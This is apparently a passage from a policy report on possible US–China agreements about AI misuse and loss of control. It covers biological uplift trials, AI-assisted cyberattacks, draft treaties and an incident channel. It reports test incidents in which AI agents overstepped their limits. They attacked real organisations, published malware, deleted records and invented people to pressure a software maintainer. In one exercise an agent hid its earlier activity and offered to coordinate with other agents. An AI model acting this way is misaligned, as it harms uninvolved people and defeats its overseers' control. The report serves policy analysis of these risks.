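The trial turned out to be too small. Its designers had assumed that about 19 percent of people would succeed without a model and 40 percent with one. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

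Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the group with models, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others (P = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. In an analysis planned after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but anything from a slight hindrance to a doubling remains plausible.

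Over the eight weeks, the participants who could use AI models became less convinced that the models were helping. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to show than to describe.

The trial may understate the danger because the models are now old and some participants hardly used them. It may also overstate the danger because the organisers supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. A researcher who worked on the trial, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), called the result a mid-2025 snapshot. In November 2026, Reflection was still at an early stage with its own laboratory trials.

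### Why a high score need not mean a successful attack

A simple calculation shows how a model can give expert advice and still leave most attacks failing. The numbers are invented. Suppose that an attack has five stages, two that depend on knowledge and three on physical work, and that a novice has an even chance at each:

0.5² × 0.5³ ≈ 3 percent

A model then raises the chance of success at each knowledge stage to 90 percent but doesn't help with the physical work:

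0.9² × 0.5³ ≈ 10 percent

The model triples the novice's chance of success, but nine attempts in ten still fail. Someone with good laboratory skills who lacks the specialist knowledge has a 90 percent chance of success at each physical stage, so the same model raises their overall chance from about 18 percent to 59 percent. That is an uplift of 41 percentage points, compared with 7 for the novice.

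This is a reason to worry more about people with some training than about complete beginners. Chan and colleagues expect people with basic university biology to gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues recruited people with almost no laboratory experience, so their trial provides little evidence about this group. The review also cites an analysis arguing that researchers overstate the importance of hands-on skill. If so, the physical stages are easier for the novice than in the example, and a model helps the novice more.

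Forecasters expect laboratory uplift to increase real-world risk less than proportionately. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is an informed guess, and forecasters in the same project had overestimated how well both groups in the original trial would do.

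### Developers' own assessments

Developers can test their newest models before release and with the safeguards removed, so their assessments are more current than the academic trials. But developers also have a conflict of interest, because they want to sell the models they are assessing.

In an April 2026 assessment, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise to write a laboratory protocol for producing a virus. Graders looked for 18 kinds of error, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for the 10 using the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos group did significantly better than six people with only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and even the best attempt had two of these errors.

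Two months later, Anthropic reported stronger results for Mythos 5 in a harmless exercise on protecting a crop from disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. But when five other teams of non-experts planned a biological attack, every plan had critical gaps.

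Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1, a later model, as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons. It does so as a precaution, because it finds it hard to be sure either way. It also concluded that the model could not replace the few specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon. The biologists who tested the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means it saves an expert meaningful time.

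MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that the conclusion about new weapons rests mostly on exercises that people had to judge. Such judgements can differ widely. Two of the chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Developers also don't share a baseline. In April Anthropic measured uplift against the tools available in 2023, so its result included almost everything chatbots have added since then. If an agreement required developers to report "uplift" without fixing the baseline, their figures would not be comparable.

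### The record of cyberattacks

In November 2025, Anthropic published its account of the China-linked espionage campaign, which it attributed with high confidence to a state-sponsored group. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each operation. Claude sometimes reported false findings to the attackers, so they had to check its results.

Models then became much more capable. The software flaws that Mythos Preview found in April 2026 were one sign of this. OpenAI had rated its earlier models "High" for cyber capability, but it announced during the year that it could no longer rule out "Critical", the next level up and the highest on its scale. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical.

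OpenAI applies that rating if a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also applies the rating if a model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The rating covers what the model can do with the right tools and access. OpenAI strengthened its protections before releasing Astra, so the rating doesn't show how much help a criminal with an ordinary account would get.

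In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It said good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

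These warnings have no comparison group, so they can't show how many of the attacks would have succeeded without AI. They also cover only detected attacks. Still, attackers are clearly using AI, and many aren't using the most advanced models. Restricting those models may prevent the worst attacks but have little effect on ordinary ones.

### Comparing the two domains

Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a standard formula in which risk is threat × vulnerability × consequence. On that formula, a rare event can matter as much as a common one if it does enough damage. Biological and cyberattacks differ in most of the respects that matter to an agreement:

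| | Biological attacks | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequency** | Very rare | Constant, and rising in late 2026 |
| **Worst case** | A pandemic that keeps spreading after the attack | Long failures of power, banking or hospitals |
| **Attribution** | Slow, and an outbreak may look natural | Slow, and attackers can imitate one another |
| **Speed of defence** | Months or longer for a new vaccine | Often days for a software repair, longer for everyone to install it |
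| **Likely attackers** | Trained individuals, small groups, states | Criminals, state-backed groups, states |

Cyberattacks happen often enough that governments can check whether an agreement is working by counting them and looking for a change. Biological attacks are so rare that ten years without one would prove little, so governments would have to judge an agreement on biology by indirect measures, such as how well safeguards perform in tests.

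The worst case matters more for biology than for cyber. A pathogen that spreads between people can keep causing harm in countries the attacker never targeted, and nobody can recall it. A single successful attack could do more harm than many years of cybercrime, which justifies strict precautions even though the evidence of uplift is weaker. There is no sign yet that AI can produce such a pathogen on its own. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which researchers used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and confirmed in the laboratory that it worked.

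Identifying the attacker is difficult in both biological and cyber attacks. The FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect in the anthrax letters of 2001. Cyber attackers can also plant false evidence, which is one reason Kyle Chan wants a hotline. AI can occasionally make attribution easier. Anthropic could investigate the 2025 campaign because the attackers were using its service.

Defenders can respond much faster to a software flaw than to a new disease. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. A restriction that delays attackers by a few months is therefore more useful against cyberattacks, because defenders can use the time to repair the flaws that a new model finds.

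### Non-state actors and states

Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting advice from AI, but to remain limited by their lack of skill and equipment. Organised groups can do more with the same advice because they can pool skills and equipment. Insiders at a laboratory already have access and can get round many of the checks that would stop an outsider. For example, the FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters. States start with more expertise, so their relative gain may be smaller, but a small improvement to a well-equipped weapons programme could do more harm than a large improvement to a novice's plan.

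Several states likely maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, according to the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites. Those states have their own scientists and would depend less on a chatbot than non-state groups would. They also have a reason not to release a contagious pathogen, because it could spread to their own people. That risk may not deter a group that wants mass death. Most of the biological danger that AI adds therefore probably comes from non-state actors, especially those with some scientific training, although secret state programmes are hard to measure.

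The cyber threat is more evenly divided between criminals and states. The cheap models and resold accounts described in the British report suggest that criminals are behind much of the recent increase, but state-backed groups can use the same tools. At least one probably used a commercial model in the 2025 espionage campaign. States also have the most use for the strongest capabilities, since they have the staff to exploit a newly found flaw and a reason to spend months inside a rival's networks. Qi Haotian warns against separating criminals and states too sharply, because models, cloud services and skilled people move between them.

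An agreement limited to non-state actors would therefore address most of the biological threat described here, but it would miss cyberattacks by states, which may be the most capable attackers.

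## What an agreement on misuse alone leaves out

An agreement on misuse would also not cover harm that nobody intended. In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that models had attacked real organisations during security tests. People who want agreements to cover loss of control see these cases as a warning. They also argue that misuse rules don't cover models that developers or governments use internally and don't address the race for capability, and that negotiating them may use up the political attention a broader agreement would need.

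### Attacks that nobody ordered

OpenAI was the first to disclose an incident, reporting on 21 July that models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed nine days later. Anthropic then found a fourth incident, from January, and searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious.

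In all four cases, Claude models were doing an exercise to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An unreleased Anthropic research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped once it recognised that they were real. When Anthropic reran that case from earlier points, the model usually carried on.

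Anthropic also reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise with similar features, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict behaviour elsewhere.

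The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm.

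Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions. This rate is a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave, because some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, and faulty instructions in some runs made the exercise appear to have no legitimate solution.

Anthropic found no concealment or coordination between agents in its four cases. The British institute found both in a single exercise, in which an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and left messages offering to work with other agents. A government that relied only on Anthropic's cases would have judged Mythos 5's behavior to be less serious.

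A misuse agreement would not have covered any of these incidents, because the testers wanted the models to attack a simulated target and nobody intended real harm. The incidents were not loss of control in the strict sense either, since the British institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The models kept to their assigned tasks, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The incidents are therefore good evidence of recklessness, but much weaker evidence that a model would try to escape human control permanently.

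Anthropic found that one kind of misuse safeguard, the cyber filters on its public model Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But testers switch such filters off to measure how dangerous a model could be. An agreement that required more of these tests without rules for containing them could lead to more accidents of the same kind. Containment rules would add little burden, so this risk is a strong practical reason for an agreement to cover accidents as well as deliberate harm.

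### Models that never reach the public

Account checks and customer monitoring apply when outsiders use a model, but the research model in Anthropic's third case had no customers. UK AISI warns that capable agents in "an internal research or privileged-access setting" can also cause harm by going beyond what their operators authorised.

Testing a model before staff use it may not be enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before letting more of its staff use the model as an agent, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. The institute concludes that developers should expand access in stages, watch models while they work and renew their authorisation regularly.

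Internal use will matter more as models do more of the research on their successors. A model with a hidden flaw could influence the next one before any customer had used either.

Governments also use models that the public can't. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) says the head of the US National Security Agency confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. Anthropic had withheld the model from wide release at the time. Rules on customers would not affect this kind of use, and a government is unlikely to let a rival inspect it.

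A misuse agreement could require developers to vet staff and protect model weights, because employees can misuse models too. Those rules would control the people with access to a model, but someone would still have to monitor the model's own behavior, even if all of those people were trustworthy.

### The race and the limits of political attention

Supporters of a misuse agreement like that it lets each country build whatever it wants, but Miotti considers this its main defect. He argues that the leading companies are trying to build superintelligence and that nobody knows how to control it. Tests before release and export controls might make cyberattacks harder, but they would not stop a company from building such a system.

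Miotti also thinks time is short, because within a few years better algorithms and more efficient chips could make superintelligence possible with so little hardware that nobody could monitor it. If he is right, a misuse agreement that delayed a broader one by five years could do serious damage even if it prevented misuse.

There is little direct evidence that a narrow agreement would cause such a delay, though leaders' time is limited. The agenda in Shenzhen included AI alongside about $60 billion in tariff cuts, farm purchases and oil shipments, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first AI dialogue, in September, took place within the two countries' trade talks.

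The history of nuclear testing offers some support to both sides. The partial test ban of 1963 ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, which had caused much of the public alarm. Testing continued underground, and a comprehensive ban did not open for signature until 1996 and has still not entered into force. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed the partial ban by only five years, so a limited success did not end interest in nuclear agreements.

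### A proposal for talks on slowing down

The Center for American Progress published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shortly before the September dialogue. It did not expect a treaty, but wanted American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the OpenAI incident and then ask whether China was open to developing ways to slow frontier AI if a serious threat emerged.

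The think tank hoped for five results:

- a "red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI
- a working group on slowing development
- a joint declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public
- a statement by both presidents on the risk of losing control.

The argument depends on self-interest and requires little trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power, and an AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing is probably most worried about an American company releasing a model too quickly under pressure from competitors and investors. That is a guess, although Xi has said publicly that AI must always remain under human control.

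Publishing safety research is the most debatable proposal. The think tank argues that good control techniques give no country a lasting advantage, and that Americans would benefit if Chinese developers used them. But sharing these techniques might increase the risk of misuse because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue, a more obedient model also obeys people who want to cause harm.

The United States and China agreed on an incident channel and another round of talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which refer to the "risks and benefits" of the technology. Neither quoted passage mentions slowing AI development or losing control of AI. Earlier that month, Treasury Secretary Bessent had ruled out a pause, saying China wouldn't join one.

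### A proposal to halt development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to stop the development of superintelligence altogether. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets limits on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
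|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to move to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

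The treaty would also restrict research on better training methods, since these methods let developers build stronger models with the same computation. A council led by the United States and China would govern by unanimous agreement. Members could impose sanctions on anyone trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, launch cyber or military operations against their facilities.

MIRI thinks such severe measures are justified because a mistake with superintelligence could be irreversible. The draft argues that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. MIRI treats reduced misuse as a side benefit of a halt, which would also keep stronger models out of attackers' hands. It hopes this benefit will attract governments that worry less about loss of control.

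A halt could stop attackers' tools from improving much, but it would leave them with the tools they have. The draft lets people keep using current AI, and attackers were already using cheap open models by late 2026. A treaty aimed at loss of control would therefore still need separate rules against misuse.

The draft acknowledges that countries would give up useful advances, the United States would lose its technological lead, and inspections could expose secrets. It also states that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

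### How an agreement's aim affects its terms

Governments would also need to decide when a limit on AI should end. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that to do this, they must agree on why they adopted the limit.

Suppose two countries agree to limit the computation used to train AI. The first fears engineered pandemics, and the second fears AI that nobody can stop. Three years later, developers have safeguards that reliably block help with biological weapons. The first country wants to raise the limit because its problem seems solved, but the second sees no reason to. Because they signed the same text for different purposes, their disagreement appears only when one no longer wants the limit.

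Preventing misuse and preventing loss of control also require different tests. For misuse, Finke suggests paying testers well to try to get harmful answers from a model. In one such exercise, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases in about 3,000 hours of work. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. For loss of control, a test might require researchers to explain a model's outputs in terms of the concepts it uses internally, but they have no agreed way to judge whether such an explanation is complete.

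Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would cover misuse, uncontrolled AI and severe social disruption. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. MIRI would require 12 months' notice, so that other members could make sure the departing country was unable to build superintelligence. Finke's shorter period would help members stay ahead of a country outside the agreement.

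An agreement limited to misuse would depend less on these clauses. Countries could keep account checks and incident reports in place indefinitely without giving up much, whereas a limit on training would require them to give up more as the benefits of further training grew.

### Replies to the case for a broader agreement

Critics can point out that experts disagree about the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most thought the chance was lower, and a government that shared their view might reasonably refuse to halt development.

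But governments discuss biological misuse even though the evidence on it is also uncertain. The survey concerned a future technology, and governments that disagree about superintelligence can still agree that an agent should not break into a stranger's computer during a test.

A better objection to MIRI's treaty is that limits on capability greatly increase the reward for cheating, as the earlier payoff example shows. This objection is weaker against a red phone or containment rules for tests, which let both countries keep developing AI. Opponents may still suspect that talks about loss of control will lead to limits on development. They have some reason to, since the Center for American Progress openly wants governments to have that option.

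Supporters of a narrow agreement can also argue that it is the natural first step, and MIRI largely agrees. In its suggested path, the United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then set up secure communication channels and notify each other of major training runs, and only after that negotiate limits.

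The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to announce the larger goal at the start. Announcing it might deter governments that want only a misuse agreement, but withholding it could create the dispute over purpose that Finke describes. MIRI's first step is also harder than it looks because it would restrict the two governments' own hackers, whereas the talks in 2026 began with non-state actors.

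### Statements on human control

By November 2026, it was hard to argue that loss of control was too disputed to discuss. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Xi made a similar appeal in Shenzhen the next month, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent then said the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI.

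That understanding extends an earlier one. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes an agreement, reached in Lima under President Biden, that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

"Human control" has more than one meaning. A rule that an officer must approve an attack limits what the armed forces may delegate to AI, but it does not ensure that engineers can stop a system that evades their instructions. Bessent's wording also varied between "any military decisions" and "major" military operations, so it is unclear which military decisions the promise covers.

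The governments don't clearly share a vocabulary either. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese announcement still called it AI. Trump uses the new term for AI in general, so what American officials call "SI incidents" need not involve systems smarter than humans. BigGo Finance reported that, after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a specific definition.

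The statements therefore support further talks but are not enough for a binding rule on loss of control. Negotiators could avoid part of the problem by defining a reportable event, such as an AI agent gaining access to an outside system without permission. Governments could then exchange warnings without first agreeing on whether AI might escape human control.

### Measures that address both risks

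Several measures would help with both misuse and loss of control, though rarely to the same extent. The ratings below are judgements and assume that developers and governments carry out each measure properly.

| Measure | Against misuse | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| **Pre-release testing** | **Strong.** Testers can measure dangerous abilities and try to defeat safeguards. | **Partial.** A model may behave differently in real use, and Anthropic's tests missed the severity of the 2026 problem. |
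| **Weight security** | **Strong for closed models.** It stops thieves from removing safeguards. It can't recall open weights. | **Partial.** It makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere, but not for it to cause harm inside the developer. |
| **User monitoring** | **Strong on a developer's own service.** Staff can detect suspicious requests and close accounts. | **Weak by itself.** Developers also need to monitor agents that their own staff use. |
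| **Incident reports** | **Partial.** They arrive after an attempt, but help others block the same attacker. | **Partial.** They reveal behaviour that tests missed, if the developer notices and reports it. |
| **Training limits** | **Partial.** They slow the arrival of stronger tools but leave existing models available. | **Potentially strong.** They could prevent the most dangerous systems from being built, but better algorithms would weaken them. |

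## Talks and an incident channel between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and open an incident channel, a direct line for each government to warn the other of a serious AI incident. By early December neither government had published a definition of an incident or named the office that would send a warning. The channel could help stop a crisis caused by a misunderstanding, but it gives neither side a way to check what the other tells it.

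### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called them "constructive" (Xu and Yang, *Talks open window for cooperation*, 2024), but they had different aims. In Geopolitechs's view, Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had seen earlier climate talks. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

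A second round seemed likely that August, after Wang Yi met the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, in Beijing. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* translates the Chinese announcement. But the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Only the understanding on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi had reached in Lima remained. Trump and Xi called for more cooperation on AI when they met in Busan, South Korea, in 2025, according to Zheng Lefeng, writing in the same collection as Chan.

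After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent announced his "protocol" on non-state actors. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two governments would hold a dialogue, but its spokesman described a much broader purpose. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes him on promoting AI and improving its governance, with no mention of terrorists or criminals. Trade negotiators reportedly took over coordinating AI issues, which a commentary from Fudan University calls practical because the trade teams already met often.

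The United States proposed the incident channel on 20 September, when Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. They suggested that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Greer said that chip export controls were not up for discussion. China's account of the meeting listed AI among the subjects but did not respond to the proposal. Within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced that they had agreed to a channel.

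Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent then announced the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. He said competition over AI would not affect the understanding. AsiaOne reported that in the same interview he called an American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using.

The presidents plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce as business for that meeting, but not AI. The meeting may still matter more to Washington than the summit itself. In July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported that the United States had hollowed out the G20's own agenda.

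### How the American and Chinese texts differ

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the two September announcements, which are nearly identical. The surrounding statements differ more. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes a separate Chinese account of the Washington meeting, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting.

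| | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the technology** | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
| **Next round of the dialogue** | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| **Subject of the dialogue** | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits; a separate account adds preventing "misuse and abuse" |
| **Incident channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
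| **Shenzhen meeting** | Both presidents agreed that humans must be involved in major military operations | Xi called for AI to remain under human control |

The difference over Shenzhen is more serious than the one over November, which hardly matters, or the use of two names for one technology, which translators can handle. Bessent described an agreement about military operations, while Xinhua reported a general appeal by Xi and mentioned neither the military understanding nor the incident channel. Governments often leave things out of such accounts, so the omission doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong. But if an American official later accused China of breaking the understanding, the official couldn't cite Xinhua's account as evidence that China had agreed to it.

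The two countries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An AI agent that broke into a military network might therefore fall under the AI channel, the military one or both. The published announcements don't explain how the two channels would relate to each other.

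### An alert, step by step

A warning would go through five steps. Neither government has published rules for any of them.

1. *Trigger: not settled.* In New York the Americans proposed warnings about national security events, but the September announcements refer only to "incidents". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define the term. A broad definition would flood the channel, because cyberattacks happen constantly. A definition that required proof of AI involvement could delay a warning for days, since a victim often can't tell at first whether a person or an AI agent is directing an intrusion.

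2. *Sender: not settled.* The first to notice an incident will often be a company, as in several of the cases from the summer of 2026. It would have to tell its own government, and officials would then decide whether to tell the rival. Bessent and He Lifeng negotiated the channel, but neither the US Treasury nor China's trade team runs its country's cyber defences.

3. *Content: not settled.* Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what each side would tell the other. A useful warning would give the time of the incident, the kind of system affected, whether the attack was continuing and what the sender wanted the other government to do. It could leave out how the sender had detected the attack.

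4. *Receiver: not settled.* Someone must be on duty at any hour, understand the message and have the authority to call companies. That person's superiors must also want to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

5. *Response: not settled.* No published rule requires the receiver to acknowledge a warning, investigate it or preserve records. Nor does any rule ask the sender to delay retaliation while it waits. Bessent presented the proposal as a means of communication rather than a treaty, so the response may remain voluntary.

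The two governments may have agreed on some of these points privately. But keeping the rules secret would make the channel less useful, because AI companies can't tell which incidents to report without knowing what it covers.

### An attack that seems to come from China

The disguised attack that worries Chan is the clearest case for a channel. Suppose a ransomware group in a third country rents servers in China and uses an AI agent on them to break into an American hospital chain and lock its patient records. The hospitals start turning ambulances away. American investigators trace the intrusion to Chinese addresses, and some officials want to retaliate against Chinese networks that night.

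Washington instead warns Beijing that the attack is continuing, lists the addresses and asks Beijing to find out who rented the servers. Chinese officials contact the hosting company, which discovers that the customer used a stolen identity and connected from abroad. The company shuts the servers down, and Beijing sends the payment and connection records to Washington. American investigators compare them with their own evidence and drop the plan to retaliate.

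This depends on someone having records. If the agent ran on a closed model, its developer might be able to identify the account, as Anthropic did in the 2025 espionage campaign. If the group had downloaded an open-weight model, the developer would have no records to check, and the only records in China would be the hosting company's.

It also depends on Beijing sending more than a denial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American officials initially see a 40 percent chance that the Chinese government ordered the attack. They expect an innocent government to deny involvement 95 percent of the time and a guilty one to do so 90 percent of the time. After a denial, the chance that Beijing is guilty becomes:

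(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.95) ≈ 39 percent

The denial changes almost nothing, because a guilty government would send it too. Now suppose that an innocent government would send convincing records 60 percent of the time, while a guilty one could forge them only 10 percent of the time. If the records arrive, the chance of guilt becomes:

(0.4 × 0.1) ÷ (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 10 percent

If no records arrive, the same reasoning raises it to 60 percent. An innocent government therefore has a strong reason to share what it finds, even if doing so reveals something about its own networks. The calculation leaves out the possibility that Beijing didn't order the attack but knowingly tolerated the group.

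Chinese scholars worry about similar mistakes. Tsinghua CISS, the university centre that runs the unofficial dialogue with Brookings, has published a warning that a government could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as intentional escalation. An expert featured in the newsletter AI Safety in China fears that officials could also mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A channel limited to misuse would not clearly cover a malfunction, which the country that owned the system would need to explain.

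### What Chan's three proposals would reveal

Chan proposes emergency channels, common safeguard guidelines, and shared information about attempted misuse. All three require each government to tell a rival something it might prefer to keep secret.

The guidelines would identify high-risk uses and set common restrictions on what models may produce in cyber, chemical and biological matters. A general list would reveal little, since both governments already know they don't want a chatbot to help make nerve agents. But a guideline precise enough for others to check would show roughly where a developer's filters start to block requests, and test results would show where the filters fail. The other country's intelligence service could exploit those gaps.

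Sharing information about attempted misuse would reveal the most. Chan's list includes examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour, likely aims and the people who might be involved. The examples would show what a developer's monitoring can catch and, over time, what it misses. Some prompts might also help an attacker. A government could use the names to pursue political opponents by calling them hackers.

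The two sides could reduce these risks by exchanging patterns of behaviour without names or full prompts. Chan thinks even limited information would help each country prepare for similar attacks. American officials were apparently interested. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported before the September talks that they would ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

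An emergency channel would reveal less, and usually only during a crisis. A warning would show the rival that the victim has noticed an attack, roughly how quickly it did so, and what it still doesn't know. A reply would partly reveal how well the other government can see into its own companies' networks. In exchange, both sides may avoid retaliating against the wrong country. This may be why the channel is the first of Chan's proposals that the two governments have formally adopted, at least in outline. Chan would also use it for regular exchanges between crises, and he notes that each country would need domestic institutions to support the work.

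### How ambitious the talks should be

MacCarthy and Schonander want the least ambitious version of the talks. In keeping with their idea of parallel action, technical experts would meet regularly to compare methods of assessing models and reducing risks, without seeking a binding treaty or even shared norms. They take the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as their example. In their view, each government already wanted humans to keep control of the weapons, so the two sides negotiated only when and how to say so.

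Even this modest agenda extends beyond misuse to unreliable AI systems whose faulty code or mistaken advice could cause catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure. Under the proposal, each side would also contact the other between meetings when something urgent happens, which is close to the purpose of the incident channel.

MacCarthy and Schonander quote the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who wants the governments to define "red lines" in five areas: cyber operations that use AI, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft, and AI use by non-state actors. They also quote McGuire, who wants to go further, with agreements that would probably place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and modest constraints on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander object that such agreements would turn the dialogue into something like arms control before the two sides trust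 each other enough.

They are probably right about the order. Neither September announcement limits AI development, and the White House has ruled out anything that looks like international control. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. McGuire's constraints would also create a reason to cheat, and the dialogue has no way to detect cheating.

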